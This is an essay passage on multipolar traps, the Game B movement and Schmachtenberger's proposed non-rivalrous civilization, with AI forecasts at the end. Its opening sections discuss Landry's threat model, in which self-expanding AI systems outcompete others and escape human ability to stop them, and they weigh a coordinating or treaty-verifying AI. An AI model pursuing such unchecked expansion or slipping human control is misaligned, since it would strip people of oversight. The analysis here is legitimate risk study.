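Landry's argument is about what survives, whatever an AI wants. It differs from the worry that an AI would seek energy and money to further its goals. He compared AIs to the first cells, which had no wish to reproduce. The cells that didn't reproduce are no longer here. Rutt gave the example of 10,000 early AGIs in 2050, only a few of which tend to expand, and said that those few dominate by 2100. Landry agreed that this was the argument.

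Even a superintelligent gardener without rivals would be subject to selection. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a more cautious presentation of Landry's argument, treats a superintelligence as a population of components, so selection can act among them. Alexander's list of traps includes cancer, in which cells that copy themselves prosper until the body dies. Landry in effect predicts a similar process inside the gardener.

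Rutt asked whether people could agree to ban self-modification and any growth that humans do not direct. Landry thought this might help for a while. But every company that improves its machines forms another feedback loop, and there are too many loops to shut down, especially since people profit from them. *How 'Human-Human' dynamics give way to 'Human-AI' and then 'AI-AI' dynamics* describes how companies would bring self-sustaining AI into existence by default, after which people would find it almost impossible to stop running it. Landry thinks the only protection is for people to agree never to start, and *Substrate Needs Convergence* reaches the same conclusion. But this would require the kind of worldwide agreement that multipolar traps make difficult.

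Landry supports the fourth step partly with Rice's theorem, from computer science. The theorem shows that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So there can be no universal test for whether a program is safe for humans.

Engineers do not need a universal test, however, because they can write a program together with a proof that it behaves as intended, and reject any program that lacks one. Researchers have done this for seL4, the core of an operating system. A gardener could likewise refuse to install unproven parts. Landry's better point is that nobody can fully know a system's inputs or predict its effects on the world. A proof about a program relies on assumptions about its surroundings, and these may be wrong.

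A reader of *The convergent dynamic we missed* objected that intelligent engineering already works much faster than selection. If so, a superintelligence could notice and reverse harmful changes, and it could protect its goals against copying errors. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a year. If the AI keeps three independent copies and corrects them by majority vote, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 3 in a million. With seven copies, it falls to about 1 in 30 billion.

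Ellen answered that correction has to be comprehensive as well as fast. An AI could preserve its goals perfectly and still cause a lethal side effect that nothing monitors. His essay *The Control Problem* therefore distinguishes between an AI that tries not to kill people and one that does not cause their deaths.

Biology gives some support to each side. Elephants have far more cells than people but die of cancer less often, partly because they have extra copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying. Control can therefore keep up with size. But elephants still get cancer, and none lives forever. Landry is right that a machine economy that no longer needed people would be dangerous even if its makers meant well. He has not shown that disaster is certain, which would require proving that correction must always fall behind. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues only that the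 danger is plausible.

### In defence of a coordinating AI

Apart from Landry's argument, these objections mostly assume that alignment fails, meaning that developers fail to give the AI good goals. An AI that shared human values would not favour one company, and it would care about friendship even if nobody had listed it. Alexander proposed a gardener only if it had such values. His critics can reply that people would have to be sure of its values before handing over power, since they could not take it back.

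A second defence is that an enforcer need not run everything. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might act as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as basic security, so that people hardly noticed it. His argument about the vulnerable world likewise supports only the power to stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone strongly condemns and the power to solve coordination problems between states that could otherwise devastate civilization. Such an enforcer could ban engineered plagues and leave taxes, schools and religion alone.

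But an AI strong enough to stop any state from making a plague could probably stop a state from doing anything else. Unless people keep enough power to resist it, only its own goals would keep it within its limits, and this defence would also depend on alignment.

AI could help people keep agreements without ruling them, and of the defences, this one relies least on alignment. Bostrom describes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before a surveillance system operates, and each official sees only the information the task requires. He also notes that better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify. Schmachtenberger could welcome this, since he sees agreement as a way out of a trap and secret cheating as the main difficulty.

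### An AI that only verifies treaties

Imagine that the great powers agree not to build a certain weapon and appoint an AI to check. It studies satellite images, factory records and sensor readings, and reports any violation along with the evidence. It cannot punish anyone, give orders or change the treaty.

If the powers are in an assurance game, the confidence that these reports give them may be all they need.

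Faster detection also helps in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose again that a cheating tribe gains 2 a year while nobody notices, and that once the others find out, everyone cuts and each tribe loses 7 a year. Let d be the chance each year that the tribes will still be sharing the forest the next year, and T the number of years before the others find out. Cheating pays only if d^T is less than 2/9. If the others find out after one year, restraint can last as long as d is at least 22 per cent. If they take five years, d must be at least 74 per cent, and if they take ten, 86 per cent. Good verification can therefore sustain an agreement even among parties who doubt they will be dealing with each other for long.

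This logic fails if one successful cheat can win everything, as Schmachtenberger fears with AI weapons. The alarm must then come early enough for the others to respond. If the weapon takes three years to build and the others need two years to stop it or build a defence, the AI has one year to detect the project.

The objections to a gardener have less force against a verifier. Racing states would not trust one another's AI, but each could build its own, and all the AIs could work from the same data. Their narrow goals would be useful, because each side's AI would look for the other side's violations. Landry's argument is about machines that can sustain themselves, and people would still power and repair these. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that narrow AI has uses, such as translation, although he considers much of it dangerous.

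Schmachtenberger's point about lists does apply, because a treaty has to define what it bans, and a state could build something just outside the definition. People would have to keep revising the text.

The verifier would also have some power, since a false accusation could start a war. Suppose it inspects 10,000 sites a year, wrongly flags one innocent site in a thousand, and catches the only real violation. It would raise about ten false alarms for every true one. Human inspectors would have to investigate before anyone retaliated.

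Checking for banned software might require access to a great many computers, and a government could use the same access to spy on its critics. Bostrom warns that stronger domestic surveillance is at least as likely to worsen conflict between states as to make their treaties more reliable. Structured transparency would reduce the danger only if the parties could keep any one government from overriding it.

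Finally, a verifier cannot make anyone sign an agreement. A state that expects to win an arms race may refuse one even if compliance would be easy to check.

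## Game A and Game B

Treaties and inspectors can restrain rivals without ending their rivalry. Game B began as an attempt to do without such rivalry. Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall founded Game B. Hall, a technology entrepreneur, also co-founded Neurohacker Collective with Schmachtenberger.

In a 2019 conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, Hall described Game A, the present civilization, as a race for military and economic power. This makes the multipolar trap basic to Game A. People make choices they know to be reckless because whoever holds back loses. His example was AI researchers at Google, who by his account know they are in an arms race and continue anyway.

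On Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, Rutt defined Game B as a new "civilization-level social operating system", roughly the institutions and values that a whole society runs on. The founders wanted it to be non-hierarchical, organised as a network and "metastable", meaning it would last a very long time while constantly adapting.

### From a party to spores

Rutt dated his doubts to about 1994, when he was a senior executive at a multinational publisher. He recalled in *EP 332 Worldviews* that he had realised exponential growth on a finite planet was a bad idea and that advertising helped to drive it. He later joined the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, where he and Hall found around 2008 that they saw the world in much the same way.

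In 2012 he circulated a 64-page paper, now known as the Rutt Doc. That September, eight or nine people met in Staunton, Virginia, and decided to found a political party. The Emancipation Party launched late that year with 25 to 30 core members. It called for a basic income, a new monetary system and an end to the war on drugs. At first, Game B was only a way to lead people to the party, drawn as a ramp on the group's whiteboard. Over about five meetings, most members came to think that no set of laws would change enough, and Game B replaced the party as the group's project.

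The group then split. One camp wanted to redesign institutions, while the other wanted people to work on themselves first, through meditation, psychedelics and other "psychotechnologies". Rutt leaned towards institutions, and Hall was curious about both approaches. The community, which had at most a hundred members, became bitterly divided. Rutt told Denizen that everyone involved was good-hearted, but that they had never discussed how to govern themselves because they assumed governance would emerge. He declared "spore mode", after the spores of ferns and fungi, which can lie in the ground for decades before they sprout. The episode is hard to explain with any theory that blames conflict mainly on rivalry, since these people shared an aim and still could not work together.

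Hall carried on in San Diego with Schmachtenberger and Forrest Landry, who had reached similar conclusions separately. Bret Weinstein, who had known the early group, helped spread the term. When interest revived around 2018, people who searched Facebook for "Game B" found a group that Rutt had set up in 2014 for the old members. It had been getting about one post a month, but it grew to several thousand members. Hall welcomed the attention but thought skilled marketers were turning the idea into something like pop music.

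Rutt died on 27 May 2026, aged 72. He had learned the previous autumn that he had brain cancer, and according to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*, he was working on a book about Game B until the end. A commenter on an obituary by Rowson (2026) had seen part of a series of Game B essays that Rutt was writing that year, perhaps the same project, and had discussed drawing the figures for it. The commenter hoped the family would release what they could of the unfinished work. It is unclear whether any of it has appeared.

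### Three versions

Rutt's version of Game B is a programme of experiments. He had learned from complexity science that nobody can predict how a society will develop, so he wanted many small communities to try different arrangements. Some might share all their income and others none, and people could copy whatever lasted. He thought Americans would have to take about 80 per cent less from the earth, and Europeans 60 per cent less, but he believed a society could still keep improving its software and networks as it made these cuts.

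Hall's version starts with individual "sovereignty", the capacity to respond consciously and effectively in a widening range of situations. Sovereign people can enter "coherence", in which they share information and aims so well that none gains by defecting, and a coherent group can think better than its members can alone. Hall argued on Rutt's show that bonuses and hierarchy suit factories but hinder invention. A society designed for creative collaboration should therefore out-invent Game A and eventually outgrow it.

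He illustrated this with an example in which Game A starts with a power of 1,000,000 and gains 100,000 each round, while Game B starts with 10,000 and grows by 10 per cent a round. Game B overtakes Game A in round 71. The example assumes its conclusion by letting only Game B's power compound. If Game A also grew by 10 per cent a round, Game B would always have a hundredth of Game A's power. Schmachtenberger's case for the danger of Game A depends on its technology compounding, so the two men cannot both be right about how Game A grows. Faster invention would also bring dangerous inventions sooner, unless people became wiser at least as quickly.

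Hall later moved further from technology and from the movement. On Denizen he said he had essentially no connection with the online Game B scene. He now thought people needed healing more than enhancement, to bring them back to what was ordinary before agriculture. He recommended starting with better parenting, and he distrusted communities that look good in a brochure but have not examined their foundations. Under his "Civium" proposal, people would live in small communities and do online much of the collaborating that now draws them to cities. By 2024 he had become a Christian, and he discussed his conversion with Rutt, who was raised Catholic but rejected religion at 11.

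The Game B wiki describes an "omni-win" civilization, in which everybody gains. Neither founder contributed to the wiki. Volunteers compiled it by gathering notes for their own use, and Hall thought this process was closer to Game B than the text was.

Taken literally, "omni-win" would give everyone who profits from an injustice a veto over ending it. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid the slave owners £20 million and the enslaved people nothing. The owners did not lose much, but few people would call that fair. The wiki needs to explain which losses count.

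An arrangement can also fit some of the three versions but not all. If Alexander's gardener worked as he hoped, it might make everyone better off, but it would be neither decentralised nor a product of human sovereignty. A commune of wise and coherent people could fit Rutt's and Hall's versions while polluting the river for everyone downstream.

### Is Game A one system?

The founders disagree on when Game A began. Hall told Denizen that it arose with agriculture, when people learned to organise groups too large for all their members to know one another. He compared the result to an insect colony, in which each member gives up some ability so that the whole can grow. In *Jim Rutt*, a 2025 Life Itself interview, Rutt and Rufus Pollock traced Game A to the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, which historians often treat as the start of the modern system of states. *A Journey to GameB*, a Wikiversity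 course adapted from an article by Rutt, calls Game A the status quo of Western civilization.

The term "Game A" also combines rivalry with hierarchy, consumerism, debt and loneliness. These often occur together, but rivalry and hierarchy can exist separately. A world government would be a hierarchy without rivals, and two leaderless bands of hunters can fight a war. Anyone who calls all of these one system, rather than a list of things they dislike, has to show that removing one would weaken the rest.

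Real institutions often combine features of Game A and Game B. Anyone may copy Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. Software like this is called "anti-rivalrous" because each company that improves it also helps the others. Yet employees of competing companies write much of Linux's code, and one man, Linus Torvalds, has the final say over what goes into its core.

The course lists protecting people from want among the aims of Game B. The Danish welfare state does this through compulsory taxes and a central government, and it depends on exporters that compete globally. So a society can achieve some of Game B's aims through methods that Game B rejects.

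The course recommends employee-owned cooperatives as Game B businesses. Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in the Basque Country with about 70,000 workers, gives each worker-member one vote and limits the gap between the highest and lowest pay. But it cannot opt out of competing with ordinary firms to sell washing machines and car parts. That competition bankrupted its appliance maker, Fagor, in 2013. The members shared the loss, and other cooperatives in the group took in many of the workers.

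Scientists compete too. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick hurried to find the structure of DNA partly because they feared that Linus Pauling would find it first. To win, they had to publish their discovery, which made it available to everyone. If two laboratories each have an even chance of finding a vaccine and work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 per cent. One laboratory may lose the credit, but the public benefits from the race. The desire for credit also leads some scientists to hide or invent data.

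Competition between scientists, like competition between bakeries, is therefore harmful rivalry only when a competitor can win by imposing burdens on people who have not agreed to bear them. The founders need a distinction like this because they want Game B to outcompete Game A and expect its communities to attract members from one another. Under this distinction, the contrast between Game A and Game B is a matter of degree, and it applies more easily to particular rules than to whole civilizations. Hall came close to this view on Rutt's show, where he suggested that everyone is already playing Game B, though most people are at level zero.

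### Five attractors

Rutt explained why he wanted a whole new system in an October 2014 talk, which he later published as the essay *In Search of the 5th Attractor* (Rutt, 2017). He likened societies to other complex systems, which can look stable for a long time and then change beyond recognition, as a star does when it explodes. An online summary, *Building a Fifth Attractor Before Civilizational Collapse Occurs*, illustrates this with a marble in a bowl. A big enough shock throws the marble out, and it lands in whichever other bowl is available.

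Rutt saw four bowls that he did not want:

- In neo-fascism, an authoritarian and nationalist state directs a capitalist economy. The summary points to China and Russia.
- In a new dark age, religious fundamentalists rule.
- In neo-feudalism, the owners of capital, strengthened by AI, become a permanent upper class.
- In chaos, one failure of infrastructure leads to another until civilization collapses.

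The fifth attractor was Game B. In 2019, Future Thinkers quoted Rutt's description of it as a social operating system that fits both human nature and the limits of the ecosystem.

Three of the four items on Rutt's list are forms of the oppressive order that Schmachtenberger fears, and the fourth, chaos, corresponds to the breakdown he describes. Rutt's longer list is more useful in one respect, because it names existing movements that people can oppose separately. For example, guarding against a fundamentalist government takes different work from guarding against a landlord class with robots.

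The list leaves out the possibility that people repair the present system. The depression of the 1930s helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany, but in Sweden and the United States it led to reforms, and both remained democracies with market economies. Rutt would reply that no reform can make endless material growth sustainable. Even if that is true, people could build a fifth attractor while repairing the present system. The course asks its students to help prevent a premature collapse of Game A, since Game B is nowhere near ready to replace it.

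### A journey in four stages

The course divides the transition into four stages, with dates it calls extremely crude, and assumes that no great catastrophe will come first.

| Stage | Expected start | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| PreB | Already under way in 2021 | People prepare and find one another |
| ProtoB | 2021 or 2022 | Communities try to live a whole Game B life |
| EarlyB | About 2045 | Two or three million people live in a territory where no state has authority over the communities |
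| Game B | About 2090 | Hundreds of millions of people make almost everything they need |

Each step is supposed to be within the "adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for what can be reached directly from what already exists. People begin by paying off debts, learning practical skills and holding potluck dinners. Later they might share a school or a building. When a group finds something that works, it writes instructions that others can adapt.

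A ProtoB could range from ten members to millions, but the course suggests building the larger ones from units of at most 150 adults. These units are called Dunbars, after the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who estimated that people can keep up relationships with about 150 others. Hall's reason for the limit is that people who expect to meet again have less to gain by cheating, which can also keep the ten tribes from cutting their forest. If each person deals with ten randomly chosen others a day, any two people would meet about every 15 days in a village of 150, but about once in 270 years in a city of a million.

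The reasoning is sound, but 150 is not a sharp threshold. Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues redid Dunbar's calculation in 2021 and found that the data were consistent with group sizes from about 4 to 520 people. City-dwellers also return to the same shops, and courts, credit records and customer reviews preserve some of the information they would otherwise have to remember.

Each community would have a membrane, a boundary with rules about which people, goods and messages may cross it. The rules might require newcomers to make a real effort to join, or keep out smartphones and media that carry advertising. The course compares this to how Amish congregations decide which technologies to accept. The durable commons Ostrom studied also had clear boundaries. But if a demanding membrane admits only healthy, solvent and cooperative people, a ProtoB's success will be weak evidence of how the same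 rules would work for everyone else.

Rutt told Denizen that the communities should not be isolated villages and should agree on protocols for trade and migration early on, much as the internet grew from shared rules for sending data. The course also proposes guilds that would link people in the same trade, such as bakers, across different ProtoBs. It suggests "parasitizing" Game A by outcompeting ordinary companies and investing the profits in Game B. It acknowledges that opening an advertising agency would be ironic for a movement that shuns advertising.

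The hardest step is from ProtoB to EarlyB. A single community of 150 people in 2022 would have to grow by about 53 per cent a year to reach 2.5 million in 2045. A hundred such communities would still need to grow by about 25 per cent a year. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that early Christianity grew by about 40 per cent a decade, and at that rate 150 people would become about 325 by 2045. The political step, from sharing a school to freeing a territory from state authority, is even larger. The course suggests that this could happen through a state's collapse, a friendly takeover of its government or a revolution. Even then, armed neighbours might not leave the territory alone.

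### What people built

The Emancipation Party declined within a few years. Its members tried to build their own online platform from Reddit's source code and to raise money from philanthropists, but the community broke up. The Facebook group produced 18 or 20 subgroups on topics such as parenting and education. Rutt was executive producer of the film *An Initiation to Game~B*, according to his biography on Clearer Thinking.

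One small institution put the ideas into legal form. A makerspace in Staunton, Virginia, a workshop where members share tools, adopted a "Council of Guilds" as its government and won approval from state regulators and the federal tax authority. The council governed only the workshop, not the rest of its members' lives.

The record of ProtoBs is much thinner. According to the course, written in 2021, no group was yet living a whole Game B life. On Denizen, Rutt called ProtoBs the most exciting development in the movement, but neither he nor Hall named one that was running. No well-documented community seems to have reached the scale or completeness that the plan requires, so the plan remains mostly untested.

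Some of the movement's effects were personal. In *RIP Jim Rutt (1953-2026), and Thoughts On Philanthropy And Culture-Building*, Laurenson (2026) recalls that Game B people adopted her immediately in 2013, although their abstract talk exasperated her. In 2024, when she was raising a small child alone and short of money, Rutt sent her one of the anonymous "microgrants" he gave to people in the liminal web.

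Israel's kibbutzim offer better evidence about the plan than anything Game B has built. Since 1910 they have grown into a network of about 270 communities with more than 100,000 residents. They traded, pooled services and helped one another, as Rutt wanted ProtoBs to. For decades most paid all members equally. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, the majority introduced unequal pay, and the economist Ran Abramitzky found that better-educated members had been more likely to leave. So small cooperative communities can last for generations and work together on a national scale. But the kibbutzim had a state to protect them, and they changed their rules partly because their most employable members could earn more outside.

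## The proposed redesign of civilization and whether it could survive rivals

Unlike the kibbutzim, the civilization Schmachtenberger proposes would have no state to protect it. He outlined it on Future Thinkers and The Jim Rutt Show as a set of criteria any lasting civilization would have to meet. He told Rutt that nobody had yet specified the new system adequately, and that this had to be done before planning how to reach it.

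### Sharing instead of owning

Schmachtenberger traces much rivalry to ownership. When someone owns a drill, nobody else can use it, even while it sits unused in a garage. So people compete to own things, and they value what is scarce over what they need. Air has no price, so companies pollute it, while miners clear forests to dig up gold that is stored in a vault.

On Future Thinkers, he gave the shopping cart as a counterexample. A supermarket with 10,000 customers a month needs only about 220 carts, enough for 200 shoppers at the busiest hour and a few spares. Nobody minds when another shopper takes one. He would share cars the same way. Private cars stand idle about 95 per cent of the time, and he told Rutt that a shared fleet could be about a twentieth of the present size.

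That is too optimistic, because a fleet has to cover the rush hour. If three times as many cars are on the road at rush hour as on average, and a tenth more are needed as spares, the fleet would have to be about a sixth the size of today's. Sharing rides could reduce it further. In a 2015 simulation of Lisbon, the International Transport Forum found that shared self-driving taxis and the metro could together replace nine cars in ten. Metal use would fall by less than the number of cars, because each shared car would travel much further every year and wear out sooner.

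Schmachtenberger wants access to be anti-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use benefits everyone else, whereas sharing a cart only keeps people from getting in each other's way. Someone who can travel freely to a workshop or a music studio, for example, makes things that other people enjoy. Since everyone could use everything, possessions would bring no status, and people would seek status by creating things instead. He said that nobody can rank Dalí against Escher the way they can rank two bank balances. But artists do compete for prizes and galleries, so some rivalry would remain.

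He told Rutt that he knew of no model that would work while private property lasts. He also wants to do without incentives. He had once hoped to align everyone's incentives with the common good, but he came to think that rewards and punishments replace people's own judgement with somebody else's. Many supermarkets, however, rely on an incentive to get their carts back, requiring a coin deposit to unlock one, because people used to abandon them in the street.

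### Atoms, energy and bits

The design would also close the open loops that Schmachtenberger blames for depletion and pollution. Manufacturers would take apart an old battery and use its atoms to build a better one. He would keep separate accounts for atoms, energy and bits (units of information) because their limits differ. The earth has a fixed stock of each metal, so the metal has to be reused. Sunlight supplies new energy every day, but in limited amounts. A program costs almost nothing to copy. At present the same dollar buys all three, and investors prefer software because a single success can bring enormous returns. His example was the messaging company WhatsApp, which sold for $19 billion. He thinks this preference draws money away from the physical systems that software depends on.

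Separate accounts would make physical limits harder to ignore, but people would still have to weigh one resource against another. Suppose one battery design needs 2 kilograms of copper and 5 kilowatt-hours of energy, and another needs 1 kilogram and 10 kilowatt-hours. To choose between them, an engineer needs a price that shows how much energy a kilogram of copper is worth. A cap on newly mined copper, like the American cap on sulphur dioxide emissions, would enforce the limit while still letting engineers use prices to choose.

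Recycling loops also lose some material in each round. If recyclers recover 90 per cent of the copper each time, about 35 per cent is left after ten rounds. If they recover 99 per cent, about 90 per cent is left.

### The bridge and the owls

Schmachtenberger objects to starting democratic decisions with a proposal. In his example, somebody suggests a bridge to shorten the drive to work. It would kill the owls nearby, so people who care about owls oppose it, and the town splits in two. He would have the town first map everything people care about around the river, then look for a design that suits them all. The bridge might go a little further along, or pontoon boats might be enough. If all the traffic serves one company, the company could move its headquarters.

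A vote can miss such solutions. If 60 commuters would each gain 2 units from the bridge and 40 owl lovers would each lose 4, a majority would approve it even though the town would lose 40 units overall. Building it upstream would spare the owls and give each commuter 1.5 units, for a total gain of 90. New York City reached an agreement of this kind in 1997. It paid for cleaner farms and sewage works upstream instead of spending billions of dollars on a plant to filter its drinking water.

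When there is no site upstream for the bridge, somebody has to lose, and the town still needs a way to decide. Mapping residents' concerns also depends on honest answers. If every stated concern limits the design, a resident can block the bridge by inventing one. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible outcomes, any rule that chooses from people's rankings without using chance either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes gives someone a reason to misstate their preferences. Schmachtenberger expects people who share everything to have little reason to lie, but commuters and owl lovers would want different things even if none of them owned anything.

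### The question about war

Euvie Ivanova, a co-host of Future Thinkers, asked him how a civilization that was not designed to win wars could avoid being destroyed by one that was. She had been reading Carl Jung's account of a Native American people who seemed serene and at one with their surroundings but were vulnerable to western invasion.

His answer there and on The Jim Rutt Show runs roughly as follows:

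1. The new society does not try to beat its rivals, because they would copy whatever it used to win and the stakes would rise for everyone.
2. It builds "strength", the ability to avoid defeat, and gives up "power", the ability to defeat others.
3. Its advantage is coherence. Its members have no reason to hide or distort information, so they decide and invent better.
4. Nobody can use coherence as a weapon, because a rival that adopts it has in effect joined.
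5. The society solves problems that others cannot, and it exports the solutions, so possible enemies come to depend on it.
6. Other societies adopt its way of organising to get the same results, and it spreads.

He offered Rutt this as a thought experiment, not as a prediction.

### Strength without power

Schmachtenberger compares strength to a body's ability to fend off viruses. Switzerland comes close to having this kind of strength. It has fought no foreign war since 1815, and it long relied on a large citizen army and fortified mountains. Its terrain and its usefulness to both sides in the Second World War also helped keep it out of war.

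Defence is often hard to separate from attack. A perfect shield against missiles would let its owner strike without fear of retaliation, so rivals would see it as a threat. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation* argues that AI makes defence and attack even harder to separate, because when states are deeply uncertain about what AI will make possible, trying to deter a rival looks in practice like trying to gain superiority. The article also says that AI creates opportunities for unprecedented security, and that the main obstacles are institutional inertia and a failure to recognise new options.

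Schmachtenberger told Rutt that rivals would have no reason to destroy a society that built no military and waged no propaganda war against them. This would remove some of their fear, but probably not all of it. Offensive realists in international relations hold that states seek as much power as they can because they are uncertain of one another's intentions (Quillette, 2026). A society that invented faster than anyone else could worry its rivals even without an army, since it might build one quickly.

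States also conquer for reasons other than fear. Tibet had a small, poorly equipped army and threatened nobody when China took control of it in 1950 and 1951. Schmachtenberger named Tibet as a case he did not want to repeat. The new society would therefore need a means of defending itself that it could afford.

### Can a rival use coherence?

Schmachtenberger told Rutt that anti-rivalrous coordination is "the solvent for weaponization itself", because people who adopt it change how they treat one another. But many groups have cooperated closely in order to fight. At Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer let the American scientists designing the atomic bomb discuss problems across departments, although the army wanted each group to know only its own part. They had a working bomb in a little over two years. Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz studied German prisoners of the Second World War and concluded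 that soldiers had kept fighting largely out of loyalty to their comrades. Full members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo gave it their property and lived communally. In 1995 the sect released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

A company can also learn cooperation from a rival while still competing with it. In 1984 General Motors and Toyota opened a joint car plant in California, where Toyota taught its methods to American workers and managers. Teams solved problems together, and any worker could stop the line to fix a fault. Quality soon approached that of Toyota's plants in Japan. General Motors spent more than a decade spreading the methods to its other factories while continuing to compete with Toyota.

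Schmachtenberger's reply to such cases, given on Future Thinkers, is that when people cooperate in order to compete, the rivalry turns "fractal" and reappears inside the team. A basketball player who wants to be named most valuable player takes a difficult shot instead of passing. Two government agencies undermine each other to get more of the same budget. By this reasoning, a society without rivalry at any level would outperform any army or firm.

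Rivalry does spread inwards in this way, but competition with outsiders can also bring a group together. Mikael Puurtinen and Tapio Mappes found in a 2009 experiment that people gave more to a common fund when their group was competing with another. In Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles's 2007 simulation of early human groups, generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders could evolve together through war, though neither would have lasted alone.

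If Schmachtenberger defined coherence to rule out hostility to outsiders as well, nobody could weaponize it, by definition. But a rival could still adopt part of it, encouraging honesty among its own people without goodwill towards foreigners. A speaker in Civilization Emerging's *War on Sensemaking II, Daniel Schmachtenberger*, apparently Schmachtenberger himself, worries about this sort of borrowing. He says people can turn psychological insights and sensemaking tools into weapons, and that he feels some responsibility when he shares them in public.

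### When cooperation spreads

Coherence must also survive people who exploit it. In a simple model, people meet in pairs. A cooperator loses 1 to give the partner 3, while a defector loses nothing and gives nothing. Let p be the chance that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator, and q the chance that a defector's partner is one. On average, a cooperator gets 3p − 1 and a defector gets 3q. If people copy whoever does better, cooperation spreads when 3p − 1 > 3q, or p − q > 1/3. This means a cooperator's chance of meeting another cooperator must be more than 33⅓ percentage points higher than a defector's.

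Here are the results when half the population cooperates:

| Chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator | Chance that a defector meets a cooperator | Cooperator's average result | Defector's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

If people meet at random, p equals q and defectors always do better than cooperators by 1. Villages, membership rules and reputations can bring cooperators together often enough that they do better than defectors.

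The model partly supports Schmachtenberger, because cooperators can do better than defectors even when they are rare. Suppose cooperators are 1 per cent of the population, and everyone has 40 per cent of their meetings with their own kind and the rest with people chosen at random. Cooperators then have an average payoff of about 0.22, and defectors about 0.02. A small community of cooperators could therefore grow without first converting everyone around it.

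But the worst a defector can do in this model is to accept a benefit and give nothing back; it cannot invade. If 10 million cooperators dealt only with one another and produced 2 units each, they would produce 20 million units. A rival with 100 million people producing only 0.5 units each would produce 50 million. If it spent 40 per cent of that on its army, the cooperators would have to spend everything they produced to match it. Even if one unit of defence could hold off three units of attack, they would need to spend a third of their output. They would be four times as productive per person, and more people might copy them in time, but they could lose a war before that happened.

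### Exporting solutions

Schmachtenberger expects the coherent society to make up for its small size by inventing more. He said that no company can legally build the best possible computer, because Apple, Google and others each own some of the intellectual property it needs. A society that pooled its knowledge could build one, and it would not waste money on marketing or on repeating research that others had kept secret. He exaggerates the legal barrier, since companies often license patents to one another, but secrecy and repeated work do waste resources.

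Openness would also help rivals catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the atomic bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Schmachtenberger himself warns that others will put a technology to their own uses, and this applies to exports too. A rival could buy a better battery, put it in drones and go on treating its people and neighbours as before. The new society could withhold its most dangerous inventions, but then it would have to keep secrets, perhaps from its own members.

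Countries that depend on the society's exports would have something to lose by attacking it. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, and many people hope this helps deter a Chinese invasion. But Taiwan also buys American weapons. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers in 1914, and they still went to war.

Schmachtenberger also gave Rutt an argument against his own design. He imagined two countries with equal populations and equal wealth, one of which limits the richest person to ten times the wealth of the poorest. If the countries were fairly large, he said, the unequal one would win any kind of war, because a man who owns nearly everything can coordinate with himself better than a million people can with one another. His proposal depends on methods of collective decision-making that would reverse this advantage, and no large society has yet shown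 that they work.

He may have conceded too much to the oligarchs. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam studied wars since 1816 and found that democracies won more than three quarters of the ones they fought, partly because they tended to avoid wars they would lose.

Defenders can also point to influence that does not depend on force. The anthropologist Scott Atran argues that moral culture and shared values are the foundations of lasting global influence, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Power beyond realpolitik* (2026). The European Union, for example, grew from six countries to 27 as new members applied to join and rewrote many of their laws to qualify. Most of these newcomers also belong to NATO, however, so the union's growth does not show that an attractive society can do without armed protection.

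### Getting there in time

Rutt mainly doubted the transition. He could accept that the new system would be great, but he said many people who had worked on Game B had never seen a reasonable path to it. The redesign has to escape the kind of trap it is meant to abolish, because the old game seems to be the only one available as long as others keep playing it. Schmachtenberger said some very rich people he had talked to saw the case for a new system but did not know how to start one.

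His solution is to begin with a fairly small number of fast adopters who build a working civilization that others can see and copy. Benjamin Life, a sympathiser quoted in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, similarly hopes that "islands of coherence" could tip the whole system into a better state.

When Ivanova asked whether anyone was building a prototype, Schmachtenberger answered, "Kind of but not really." Some communities farm sustainably and settle disputes well, but they still buy computers from Apple and fly on Boeing planes, so they have to earn money in the economy they hope to replace. A community that made its own computers and planes would probably need millions of members, and its neighbours would notice it long before it was self-sufficient.

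Even cultural change that is fast by historical standards can take decades. American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to about 70 per cent in the early 2020s, and that only required most people to change an opinion. Schmachtenberger's design would require people to give up private property and most of their present institutions, including banks and courts. According to the Game B course, a mature Game B would not arrive until about 2090.

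AI may not leave that much time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

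Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees about a 20 per cent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). He doubts that AI can keep speeding up AI research for long with a fixed supply of computing power. But Patel, who hosted the discussion, expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

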